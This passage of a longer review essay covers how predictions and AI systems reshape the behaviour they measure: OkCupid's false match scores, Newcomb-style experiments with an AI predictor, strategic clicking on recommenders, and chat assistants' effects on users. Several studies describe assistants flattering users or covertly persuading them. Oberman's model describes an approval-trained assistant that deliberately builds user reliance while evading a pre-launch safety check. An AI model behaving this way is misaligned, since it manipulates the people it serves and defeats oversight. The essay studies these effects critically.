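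Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) warn in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* that ratings distorted by seeing a prediction contaminate the data the system learns from. Of the displays they tried, graphical ones distorted ratings less than numerical ones, but none removed the effect completely. Only part of the effect came from people rating on the same kind of scale as the prediction. The surest remedy would be to ask for the rating before showing any prediction, but this is awkward for a service that uses predictions to persuade people to watch.

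### False match scores on OkCupid

The dating site OkCupid shows each pair of users a match percentage. Malysz (2016) explains in *OKCupid* that users answer questions, say how they would like a partner to answer, and rate how much each question matters to them. The site calculates, as a percentage, how well each person's answers would satisfy the other, then multiplies the two percentages and takes the square root. If his answers meet 90 percent of what she wants and hers meet 40 percent of what he wants, they are a 60 percent match. The site then lowers the percentage for pairs with few questions in common.

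Rudder (2014), one of OkCupid's founders, wrote in *We Experiment On Human Beings!* that the site's match percentage was good at predicting how long people's conversations lasted and whether they exchanged contact details. But he worried that "maybe it works just because we tell people it does." To test this, the company told pairs with a true match of 30 percent that their match was 90 percent.

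According to Malysz's figures, when such pairs saw the true score, there was a 14.2 percent chance that one would write to the other, and about 10 percent of first messages led to an exchange of at least four messages, which OkCupid counted as a real conversation. With the false score, the rates were 16.9 and 17 percent. Multiplying the two rates in each case gives about 1.4 conversations for every hundred true scores shown and 2.9 for every hundred false ones.

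OkCupid also told good matches that they were bad. First messages between these pairs led to conversations 16 percent of the time, according to Refinery29's *OkCupid Has Been Messing With Your Mind* (2014). Rudder concluded that the myth of compatibility works as well as the truth. But the figures show that compatibility matters too, because among pairs who saw a low score, good matches did better than bad ones, by 16 percent to 10. The score therefore seems to predict conversations partly because the questions reveal who will get along and partly because people see the score. Nobody could have separated these two effects using OkCupid's ordinary records, in which the displayed and true scores were always the same.

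Rudder's post doesn't give the number of users or a margin of error, so the difference between 16 and 17 percent may mean nothing. He also wrote that the suggestion makes people like each other, but four messages can't establish that. They may show only that people who trust the site give a highly rated match more of a chance. *Does Homogamy Matter* (Wade, 2014) points out that the advantage of a really good match might take more than four messages to appear. Users' trust presumably came from years of honest scores, and might not survive if the site showed everybody false ones.

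Sharabi (2021), in *Exploring How Beliefs About Algorithms Shape (Offline) Success in Online Dating*, surveyed online daters before and after a first date. Their belief that the matching algorithm worked mattered more to the date's success than whether it did. Because the study was a survey, it can't rule out that the believers were simply more optimistic about dating.

Rudder defended the test by arguing that every website experiments on its users all the time. That argument justifies comparing two page designs better than it justifies telling people a number the company believed to be false. Grimmelmann (2015), in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, argued that experiments without consent or institutional oversight raise serious ethical and legal concerns. He and another law professor, Leslie Meltzer Henry, alleged that OkCupid and Facebook, which had manipulated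 its users' news feeds, had broken federal and Maryland law. They relied on a 2002 law that, as MediaPost reports, requires researchers to get people's informed consent. Both companies denied wrongdoing, according to the University of Maryland's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?*

OkCupid corrected the scores afterwards. In the interview *It's Not OK Cupid*, Zwillich and Rudder discussed people who might have missed a good partner because of a false low score, and Rudder replied that the company had notified every user who sent a message during the test. But someone who saw a false low score and decided not to send a message may never have found out.

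### Two boxes and a predictor

OkCupid's users saw the prediction. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their choices when they know only that a prediction exists. Its four studies, with 1,305 participants, were based on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A participant sees two boxes. Box A contains $1. Box B contains $3 if an AI system has predicted that she will take only Box B, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. The prediction is already final, and she doesn't know what it was.

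| | AI predicted "only Box B" | AI predicted "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only Box B ("one-boxing") | $3 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes ("two-boxing") | $4 | $1 |

A participant gets $1 more by taking both boxes, whatever the AI predicted. But in the first study, 41 of 100 people took only Box B when told that an AI had made the prediction, compared with 26 of 100 when told that a random picker wheel had determined the contents.

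The difference was larger in the second study, which had 601 people: 15.3 percent one-boxed with a random generator and 45.0 percent with an AI. In another version, people first chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked about the last expensive thing they had bought and their attitude to luck. Its instructions were to make people feel "Understood" and "Predicted", and to end by stating clearly that it knew what they would do next, without revealing which choice it expected. In this group 42.0 percent one-boxed, so the conversation had no detectable effect beyond that of the word "AI". Across both studies, an AI predictor multiplied the odds of one-boxing by 3.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.45 to 4.70.

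A third study used stories instead of boxes. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will pursue interviews elsewhere, and you must accept or decline an interview with another company. Across three such stories, people gave up the extra option 10.6 percent of the time when there was no prediction, 26.7 percent when an AI had made one and 36.6 percent when a human expert had. The AI's predictions had less effect than the expert's, and some participants said they distrusted AI or disapproved of its use in such decisions. The answers had no effect on anyone's pay or career, so they are weaker evidence than the choices between boxes.

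### Why taking one box need not be irrational

The argument for taking both boxes is that the choice can't change what is in Box B, while the argument for taking only Box B is that the choice is evidence of what is in it. If an AI predicts 90 percent of people correctly, those who take only Box B get $2.70 on average, and those who take both get $1.30. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about which argument is better, and Naito and Shirado do not treat taking only Box B as irrational in itself.

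How accurate the AI has to be depends on the amounts. If S is the sure amount in Box A and L is what Box B might contain, someone who treats her choice as evidence should take only Box B when she thinks the chance of a correct prediction is greater than

(L + S) / 2L

which is two thirds in this game. In the second study, people facing an AI guessed on average that it would be right about 62 percent of the time. At that accuracy, one box is worth $1.86 and two are worth $2.14, so the average participant should have taken both on either argument. Some people must have guessed higher, but the guesses of one-boxers and two-boxers did not differ detectably.

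Naito and Shirado therefore think the choice also depends on whether someone sees her final decision as tied to the one she expected to make. Their best statistical model mixes both kinds of reasoning, but it fits only slightly better than one in which everyone treats the choice as evidence.

Some one-boxers gave a reason that fits neither argument. They expected the AI to predict that they would play safe and take both boxes, so they took only Box B to outwit it. If the AI did predict that, Box B was empty and they got nothing. Some of the 40-odd percent had therefore misunderstood the game rather than deferred to the AI. It is unclear how many, because only a selection of comments was published.

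There was also no real predictor. In the first study, the software always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who left Box A behind lost $1. Naito and Shirado estimate that one-boxing reduced earnings by 10.7 to 42.9 percent, depending on what the software might have predicted. About 43 percent of people facing an AI one-boxed. Each lost $1, which was a quarter of the money available if the software predicted one-boxing and all of it if the software predicted two-boxing.

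The participants had no evidence that the AI could predict anything, and other research suggests that people need little evidence to believe such predictions. In *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about how they would invest, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. People generally found the predictions convincing, and those who believed the astrology also tended to believe the AI. They rated unflattering predictions 1.19 points lower for validity on a seven-point scale. The experiment didn't test whether the predictions changed how people invested.

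### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In their fourth study, Naito and Shirado had 201 people play five rounds and told them the prediction and the result after each. For about half the participants the software always predicted one-boxing, and for the rest it always predicted two-boxing. The software never updated, but its overall accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent because more participants came to choose what it predicted. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy and warn that an observer could mistake it for an improvement in the AI.

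The warning is sound, but the prediction may have had little to do with the change. Accuracy rose in the group whose software always predicted two-boxing, where one-boxing fell to 30.6 percent by the last round. Box B was always empty for this group, so one-boxing paid nothing and taking both boxes paid $1. People might have learned to take both from the payoffs alone, without any story about an AI. In the other group, taking both boxes paid $4 and one-boxing paid $3, and people showed no clear movement toward either choice.

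Whether a prediction fulfils itself also depends on what people would do without it. The random generator in the second study gives a rough baseline. The table shows how often each fixed prediction would have been right:

| Fixed prediction | Random generator, one choice | AI, one choice | AI, fifth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Both boxes" | 84.7% | 55.0% | 69.4% |
| "Only Box B" | 15.3% | 45.0% | About 49% |

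A program that always predicts "both boxes" would be right about most people who face a random generator. It would be much less accurate about people who are told that an AI is predicting them, and five rounds of experience only partly restore its accuracy. The prediction "both boxes" is therefore counterperformative relative to the random generator. The prediction "only Box B" is Barnesian, since it is right three times as often with the AI as without it. People who choose only once don't see the prediction beforehand, so the AI's presence moves them towards one-boxing whatever it has predicted.

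### Clicking with the next recommendation in mind

People can also use what they know about a system to influence what it does next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player with buttons to like, dislike and skip songs, and analyzed how 657 people used it. Each person had a five-minute warm-up and then a second five-minute session. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and told the rest nothing new. In fact, the player picked every song at random from the same collection.

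People who were told that likes and dislikes mattered used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who were told that listening time mattered. The second group used the buttons less than people who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention the buttons. They had apparently assumed that likes count, as they would on Spotify, and used the buttons less because the instructions suggested otherwise.

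The researchers had also told half of the participants at the start that they would get personal recommendations at the end. These people liked or disliked 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds, and listened to each song for less time. They seem to have given up some enjoyment to train the algorithm.

One result fits this explanation poorly. If people press buttons to get better recommendations, learning which buttons count should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but it mattered about equally to those who didn't. Some participants may just have done what the instructions seemed to call for, though this wouldn't explain why the promise of recommendations led to more skipping and more clicks on other controls, which no one had asked for.

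Cen and colleagues then asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47 percent clearly described doing so, 28 percent said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. These percentages are rough because the question gave examples of the behavior and the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points for the 47 percent figure. One person who wanted more punk gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated. Others avoided liking a song they enjoyed so that their feed wouldn't fill up with similar ones, kept several accounts, or browsed privately.

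### Where revealed preference goes wrong

Suppose playing a song is worth 1 unit of utility more to a listener than skipping it, but she believes that playing it will bring her ten similar songs, each worth 0.2 less than what she would otherwise hear. The expected loss of 2 makes playing the song worth −1 overall. If she follows the logit model with a β of 1, she plays such songs 27 percent of the time. If a service fits the same model to her plays without accounting for her expectations about later songs, it will estimate the song's utility as −1 instead of +1, and more data will make the estimate more precise without correcting its sign.

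An economist could defend revealed preference by redefining the options, so that the listener prefers "skip this song and hear fewer like it" to "play this song and hear more like it". But to use this definition, the service would need to know what she expects to happen if she plays the song, and people's expectations differ. In the music player experiment, a sentence or two of instructions changed people's behavior while the method of choosing songs stayed the same. In the basic theory of performative prediction, people's data depend on the model a company deploys, but here the data depended on what people believed the company had deployed.

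This also makes it risky to compare algorithms by counting clicks, as companies do in A/B tests. Cen and colleagues point out that a new recommender might receive more likes because its suggestions are worse and users are working harder to correct it.

Banks that gamed the rating agencies' models wanted those models to misjudge their debts, whereas many of these listeners want the service to understand them better. A listener who gives a thumbs-up to a punk song they dislike, in order to hear more punk, misreports their opinion of the song but helps the service learn which genre they want. If the company interpreted a like as a request for more music of that kind, it would correctly understand what the listener wanted.

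### Teaching an AI to be fair

People may also change their behavior to influence how an AI system will treat others. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies using the ultimatum game, which Carter and Irons had used with economics students. Participants received the offers, and rejecting one left both players with nothing. Those who were told that their decisions would teach an AI how to play rejected more unfair offers than those who were not, although each rejection cost them money.

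Treiman and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to instill good habits in the AI. Kool was more cautious in *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account published by their university, WashU. He said the researchers hadn't asked people about their motives, and the experiment may simply have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. WashU reports that each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants and stakes of $1 to $6, so it is also uncertain how much people would give up if fairness cost them more.

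On either interpretation, the training data are biased in a consistent direction. Suppose a woman usually accepts an offer of $2 out of $10, but rejects it when her choices are training an AI. A model built on the assumption that she would choose the same way at any other time will estimate that fairness is worth more than $2 to her. Collecting more of her decisions won't correct this as long as she knows they are being used for training.

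The participants kept seeking fair shares after the researchers told them the training was over. If the woman's new habit lasts, she will start to reject such offers in ordinary life, and a model that was wrong about her will become accurate. But the change would have come from training the model rather than from using it, so this is related to Barnesian performativity without being a clear case of it.

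### Counterperformativity or noise

When a friend borrows a listener's phone to play heavy metal, the music service's predictions for the listener get worse. This error is noise rather than an effect of using the model, because the friend would have borrowed the phone even if the service had no model of its owner.

One of Cen and colleagues' participants deliberately produced similar records by pressing "like" on things they disliked, pressing "dislike" on things they liked, and leaving the room while videos played, so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them. This might look the same in the data as a borrowed phone, and the logit model could fit either with a lower β. But the participant did it because YouTube was predicting them, and it made them harder to predict, so the behavior is counterperformative.

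Other responses make one part of a model more accurate and another part less so:

| What the user does | Does the model's use cause it? | The model's estimate | The assumption that choices reveal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates a program closer to the displayed stars | Yes | More accurate | Less true, because the rating partly reflects the display |
| Skips a song she likes to avoid more of the same | Yes | Right about her taste, until retraining makes it wrong | Less true |
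| Likes a song she hates to get more of its genre | Yes | Wrong about the song, better about the genre | Less true |
| Likes and dislikes things misleadingly to stay unpredictable | Yes | Less accurate | Less true |
| Lends her phone to a friend | No | Less accurate | False for the friend's plays, but not because of the model |

In the first four cases, the assumption that choices reveal preferences becomes less true because people respond to a system's reliance on it. The estimates vary much more. A company that checks only whether it predicts the next rating would count the first case as an improvement.

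A company could measure how much of this happens on a real platform by repeating the music player experiment with its own users. It would keep the recommendations the same, give randomly chosen groups different but truthful explanations of how it uses their clicks, and compare what they do. Noise such as borrowed phones should be about equally common in every group, so any consistent difference would come from what people believe about the model.

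## Chat assistants and their users' values and decisions

A music service changes its listeners mainly through the songs it offers them. A chat assistant can also affect people by discussing their decisions, their opinions and the people in their lives.

Training an assistant on ratings builds in a claim about what people prefer to hear. The four-chatbot experiment by Kirk and colleagues gives some idea of what that claim is. They had trained two of the chatbots on ratings collected in 2023. They used a language model to score all four chatbots' replies from 1 to 10 on several traits, and estimated how strongly each trait predicted people's new ratings, which ran from 0 to 100.

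| Trait | Difference in trained chatbots | Rating points per unit of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | 4.88 | 2.2 |
| Flattery | +0.50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |
| Acting like a friend | +0.63 | 1.11 | 0.7 |

People rated the trained chatbots about 7 points higher on average than the other two. If these estimates are causal, flattery, including excessive agreement (sycophancy), accounts for about one of those points and specific content for about two. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026), 1,000 people discussed topics such as space exploration with an assistant that took one side. They rated the assistant as more trustworthy, competent and persuasive when it shared their opinion, so training on such ratings would reward agreement.

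If using an agreeable assistant made people like agreement more, the training's estimate of their preferences would become more accurate. The form of the model behind that estimate would become more accurate if people's preferences became steadier and they chose by them more reliably. Both changes differ from adopting the assistant's views, such as support for a new tax.

### Advice that brings choices closer together

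A common worry is that a flattering assistant pushes people further toward the choice they already favor. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 American adults and 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each person did ten tasks and started each one by indicating which way they were leaning. They then made about a third of their decisions without help, a third after chatting with a chatbot designed to resemble ordinary ChatGPT, and a third after chatting with one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chats lasted about three minutes.

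Sixty-two percent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning. But chatting with it brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together. They ended up 0.81 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.03 without a chat, a reduction of about a fifth. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent of them had expected the gap to grow.

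With the more flattering chatbot, 77 percent of the considerations supported the person's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chat. Flattery therefore works against convergence, but the ordinary chatbot also gave people useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people who expect flattery discount it. Regular AI users' choices converged more than other people's, though regular users may differ in other ways.

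These results don't suggest that people increasingly want chatbots to agree with them. People rated the more flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were slightly less likely to want to use it again. All 102 other models tested also favored the user's leaning, but this tendency has not increased since 2024. Assistants may already flatter people about as much as people like, at least on economic decisions.

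It is harder to tell whether people moved towards the chatbot's own views, because the researchers did not record what it would have chosen. The smaller errors are evidence about the form of the model. Someone who makes smaller errors on the experiment's tasks with correct answers, such as updating a probability in light of new evidence or dividing a budget to earn the largest payoff, is closer to the calculating person of economic theory and would have a higher β in the logit model. This looks like a small Barnesian effect, with the chatbot serving as a prosthesis in Callon's sense. The experiment doesn't show whether people would still choose better without the chatbot.

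### A shift in values that lasted for one task

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied values rather than choices. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when a partner prefers to stay. After each dilemma, participants rated how much they resembled 19 short portraits of people with different values.

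Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the assistants to help people think without recommending a decision or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The researchers calculated each person's "personal focus", or how highly they rated values such as achievement and independence compared with values such as tradition and concern for others. On a six-point rating scale, people who had a conversation with ChatGPT moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points relative to people who only read the summary. The shift was 0.38 points with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. People who had a conversation mostly rated personal success and influence more highly, and did not report a comparable fall in concern for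 others. After the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference was no longer detectable.

The control group also read AI-written text, so the shift must have come from the conversation or from the roughly four extra minutes it took. But no one discussed the dilemma with another person, so any attentive listener might have had the same effect.

The three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, possibly because people picked up values the assistants share. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models tend to express the values of Western, wealthy societies, but they didn't measure the values in these conversations. People did reuse some of what they had read, since their advice shared more words with their assistant's messages to them than with its messages to someone else about the same dilemma. But neither their advice nor the direction of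 their values became detectably more alike.

There is also no evidence that people moved towards what the assistants' training assumes, since how much they liked the assistant didn't predict how far their values shifted. The shifts do raise a problem for the assumption that preferences are stable. A developer who asks for people's judgments at the end of a conversation may be measuring priorities that the conversation produced and that will fade within minutes.

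### Taking personal problems to an AI

A preference for the assistant itself may last longer. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whether they would choose an AI, and separately whether they would choose a person, to talk to about personal issues.

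| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Every group used AI, but the people assigned non-personal topics serve as a comparison. They used ChatGPT as regularly as the other groups and their preferences hardly changed, so familiarity with the software alone can't explain the shift in the other groups.

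Before the study began, the group assigned personal topics was 11 percentage points more likely to choose an AI than the group assigned non-personal topics. Random assignment would rarely produce such a large difference between groups of about 330 people. The analysis includes only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, so different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial answers, which reduces the resulting bias but may not remove it.

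Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments in which 944 people described an emotional experience to either an AI or a human stranger for five minutes. The share who would choose an AI next time rose from 68 to 70 percent among people who talked to the AI, and fell from 62 to 46 percent among those who talked to a stranger. They interpret the gap between the groups afterwards as path dependence, meaning that people tend to return to whichever partner they have tried, but most of the change was towards choosing humans.

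The 28-day result comes closest so far to showing users moving towards what the training assumes. If an assistant is trained to be warm because people are thought to like talking to a warm assistant, and talking to it makes them want to do so more, then its use has made the assumption more accurate. But users may instead have learned that AI is more supportive than they expected, as people in the shorter experiments reported. That could lead them to choose it more often without changing what they want from a conversation. The study also recorded whom people said they would choose to talk to, not whom they actually turned to.

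### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, isolated the effect of flattery. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could be bad advice, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

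People generally still preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering assistant than with the neutral one. People with the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. Both effects are about a fifth of a standard deviation. Because both are comparisons with the neutral assistant, they don't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

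Ibrahim and colleagues think that getting understanding easily from an assistant makes other people seem less understanding by comparison. With the neutral assistant, people felt 0.56 points more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant. With the flattering assistant, the difference was only 0.13 points. A statistical analysis linked this narrower difference to lower social satisfaction, but it can't establish which caused which.

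In a separate study, 500 other people briefly tried all three assistants, and 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. This seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding, but their study compared a very flattering chatbot with a moderately flattering one. People may also want more reassurance about a friendship than about a savings account.

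The estimate from training that many people like flattery appears to be correct. It is less clear whether exposure to flattery makes people like it more, and so makes the estimate more accurate. The flattering assistant's advantage as an adviser appeared early in the three weeks and then persisted, as one would expect if people had liked flattery from the start. To test this, the researchers could have offered everyone the same choice of three assistants at the end of the three weeks. If people who had used the flattering one chose it more often than people who had used the neutral one, exposure to flattery would have created some of the demand for it.

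### Stable preferences and covert persuasion

Longer-term evidence suggests that people's stated preferences about AI change slowly. In Kirk and colleagues' study, 92 percent of participants still endorsed the statements they had written about 22 months earlier, and 76 percent of participants had increased their use of AI in the meantime. The researchers also sorted the preferences in the old and new statements into themes. Only the wish for personalized guidance became significantly more common, rising from 42 to 50 percent.

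This makes it unlikely that ordinary use quickly and greatly changes people's ideas of how an assistant should behave. The changes that Shi and colleagues found are still possible, since someone can want the same qualities in an assistant for two years and still bring it more of her problems. People's growing wish for personalization could mean that they are coming to want what companies offer, but without a comparison group, it could equally be due to something else that happened in those years.

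Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested deliberate persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chat assistant and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of these had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

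Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about 1 percentage point in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. The one open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points.

The covert assistant had a smaller effect than the open conversation partly because the subject never came up for 40 percent of the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the whole effect came from the other 60 percent, it was 0.057 standard deviations for them, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Passing remarks evidently have much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

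Conversations on an assigned topic can have lasting effects. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which gave some a favorable account and others a balanced one. The favorable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

These effects are shifts towards a view that the researchers gave the assistant. In the basic-income experiment, that view was the opposite of the user's, so the assistant did roughly the reverse of what training on ratings would reward. All three groups used an assistant for the full 12 weeks, so comparing them can't detect any change that ordinary use produced in everyone.

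Evidence conflicts on whether assistants harden the political views people already hold. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's stated views. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days and showed no sign of strengthening those beliefs. However, Ibrahim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI that flattered users made their political views more extreme.

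### When following advice becomes a habit

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models change in how often a person follows an assistant's advice, which none of these experiments measured directly. Oberman's example is a driver who asks for directions, finds them reliable, stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone, although the driver's goals haven't changed.

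In the model, ε is the fraction of the time that the person does what the assistant advises. The rest of the time she does what she would have done anyway. After each round,

ε_next = (1 − δ)·ε + η·(1 − ε)

where δ is how quickly reliance fades and η is how much the latest message builds it. The assistant's reward is the user's approval, which Oberman assumes rises with reliance by α for each unit of ε. The assistant can give its most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less useful one that encourages dependence and costs c in immediate approval. It also values future approval less, by a factor γ per round. Building reliance is worthwhile in an unlimited relationship if

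γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and δ is 0, which puts this threshold at about 0.91. The example uses a γ of 0.95, above the threshold. A first dependence-building message incurs a penalty of 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. The discounted gain is 0.097 if the session ends after 15 rounds and 0.102 if it ends after 16, so the message is worth sending only if the session lasts at least 16 rounds. With no limit on the number of rounds, the best strategy is to build reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows the advice 47 percent of the time, and then stop.

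A safety check before launch would find no reliance, so the system would pass. Oberman proves that capping ε from outside would limit how much more control the person can lose, and that resetting ε often enough would remove the incentive to build it up. Neither measure would undo the effects the advice has already had on her circumstances.

These results depend on several assumptions, some better supported by the experiments than others. The assumption that approval grows with use has modest support. During the first four weeks of the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale, and ratings of the experience rose from 3.75 to 3.90. But in the study of flattering assistants, people felt more understood over time but did not find the conversations more helpful.

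The model also assumes that a person either complies with advice or ignores it. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants instead seem to have discounted the flattery and used the information to reach their own decisions, a response Oberman acknowledges leaving out. The assistant in the model plans for approval over a whole relationship, whereas training on ratings of single replies doesn't directly reward approval in later rounds.

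Oberman describes resetting reliance as a memory wipe, but reliance is a habit of the user, and clearing the assistant's memory may not affect it. The assistants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study kept no memory of earlier conversations, and their users still felt more understood as the weeks went by.

Oberman leaves changes in preferences to future work, so people's preferences stay fixed in the model, but their choices become a worse guide to those preferences. Suppose a woman values cooking her own dinner and would do so every night, but her assistant always recommends ordering in. If she comes to follow its advice 47 percent of the time, a logit model fitted to her dinners would estimate the utility gap between cooking and ordering in at only about 0.1, which would suggest that she hardly cares which she does. This estimate relies on the assumption that her choices reveal her preferences,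 which was true until she began using the assistant and it changed what she chose.

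## Agents that choose on a person's behalf

The woman whose assistant kept recommending that she order in still placed the orders herself. A delegated agent, an AI system that chooses or acts for a person, could place them for her. As with the shopping agent described earlier, sales records could then fit economic theory even if no customer had changed.

*Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (Parkes and Wellman, 2015) described AI research as an attempt to build a synthetic homo economicus, which it named machina economicus. Unlike the equipment that helps Callon's economic man calculate, machina economicus would make the choices itself.

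Companies already offer such agents. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping service now includes more than 100 million products from outside merchants, and that its software can buy tens of millions of them on request. Meta's agent, Muse, can also make purchases with the user's approval.

### Testing an agent for consistency

Economists can test whether an agent chooses like homo economicus without knowing what preferences it is supposed to have. Suppose an agent spends $10 a week on drinks for an office. In the first week, coffee costs $1 a can and tea costs $2, and the agent buys 2 coffees and 4 teas. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and it buys 4 coffees and 2 teas. In each week, it could have bought the other week's basket for $8. The first purchase implies that it prefers the first basket, and the second implies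 the opposite, so no fixed preference explains both.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind, including those that arise through longer chains of purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximize some utility function within the budget. The critical cost efficiency index measures how far a record of purchases falls short of GARP. It counts a purchase as evidence of preference over another basket only if that basket would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the buyer spent. The index is the largest *e* that leaves no contradiction. In the office, the other basket always cost 80 percent of the budget, so the index is 0.8. A fully consistent record has an index of 1.

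Language models scored highly on this test early on. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average scores exceeded 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of these tasks with four newer models. In each run, a model made 25 decisions about dividing 100 points, either between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, or between itself and another player.

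| Average score | Risk | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| People, across several experiments | 0.881–0.980 | 0.860–0.967 |

By this measure, the two large models resemble homo economicus more than people do. But it doesn't measure whether the agent's choices match the preferences of the people it is choosing for. An agent that always spends half its budget on tea scores a perfect 1 even if nobody in the office drinks tea.

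Andrews proposes using such tests in training as well as evaluation, by penalizing a model for how far its score falls below 1. A model trained this way would fit the theory because its developers had used the theory to train it, which would be a deliberate case of Barnesian performativity. Andrews stresses that a coherent model could still pursue terrible goals.

The evidence is mixed on whether agents stay consistent when they take on a role. Wang and colleagues found that telling a model to act as, say, a mathematician changed its preferences but not its consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which roles such as "biotechnology expert" made violations of GARP substantially more common. The two small models became less consistent when they had to answer all 25 questions at once or pick from a list.

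A larger gap in the test is that it varies prices but keeps the wording much the same, so it can miss an agent whose choices change with the wording. For someone with $100 at stake, being certain to "keep $40" is the same outcome as being certain to "lose $60". People tend to take the sure option when the wording mentions gains and to gamble when it mentions losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), all six models did this too, with differences of 27 to 79 percentage points between the two wordings. Giving the models more information narrowed the difference in most of them but widened it in two.

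Two other recent studies also found framing effects. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that changing the framing of high-stakes decisions shifted the advice of all seven models tested more than repeating the same question did. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models answered two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem, choosing one of the options 4.3 percent of the time in the first version and 68.8 percent in the second. An agent can therefore be almost perfectly consistent in a budget experiment and still depend heavily on who wrote the description of its options.

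### Telling an agent what to want

A consistent agent still has to learn what its owner wants. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, write that this can fail either because the agent misunderstands its owner's instructions or because the owner can't put everything she wants into words. They expect better models to reduce misunderstandings, but not to remove the limits on what people can express.

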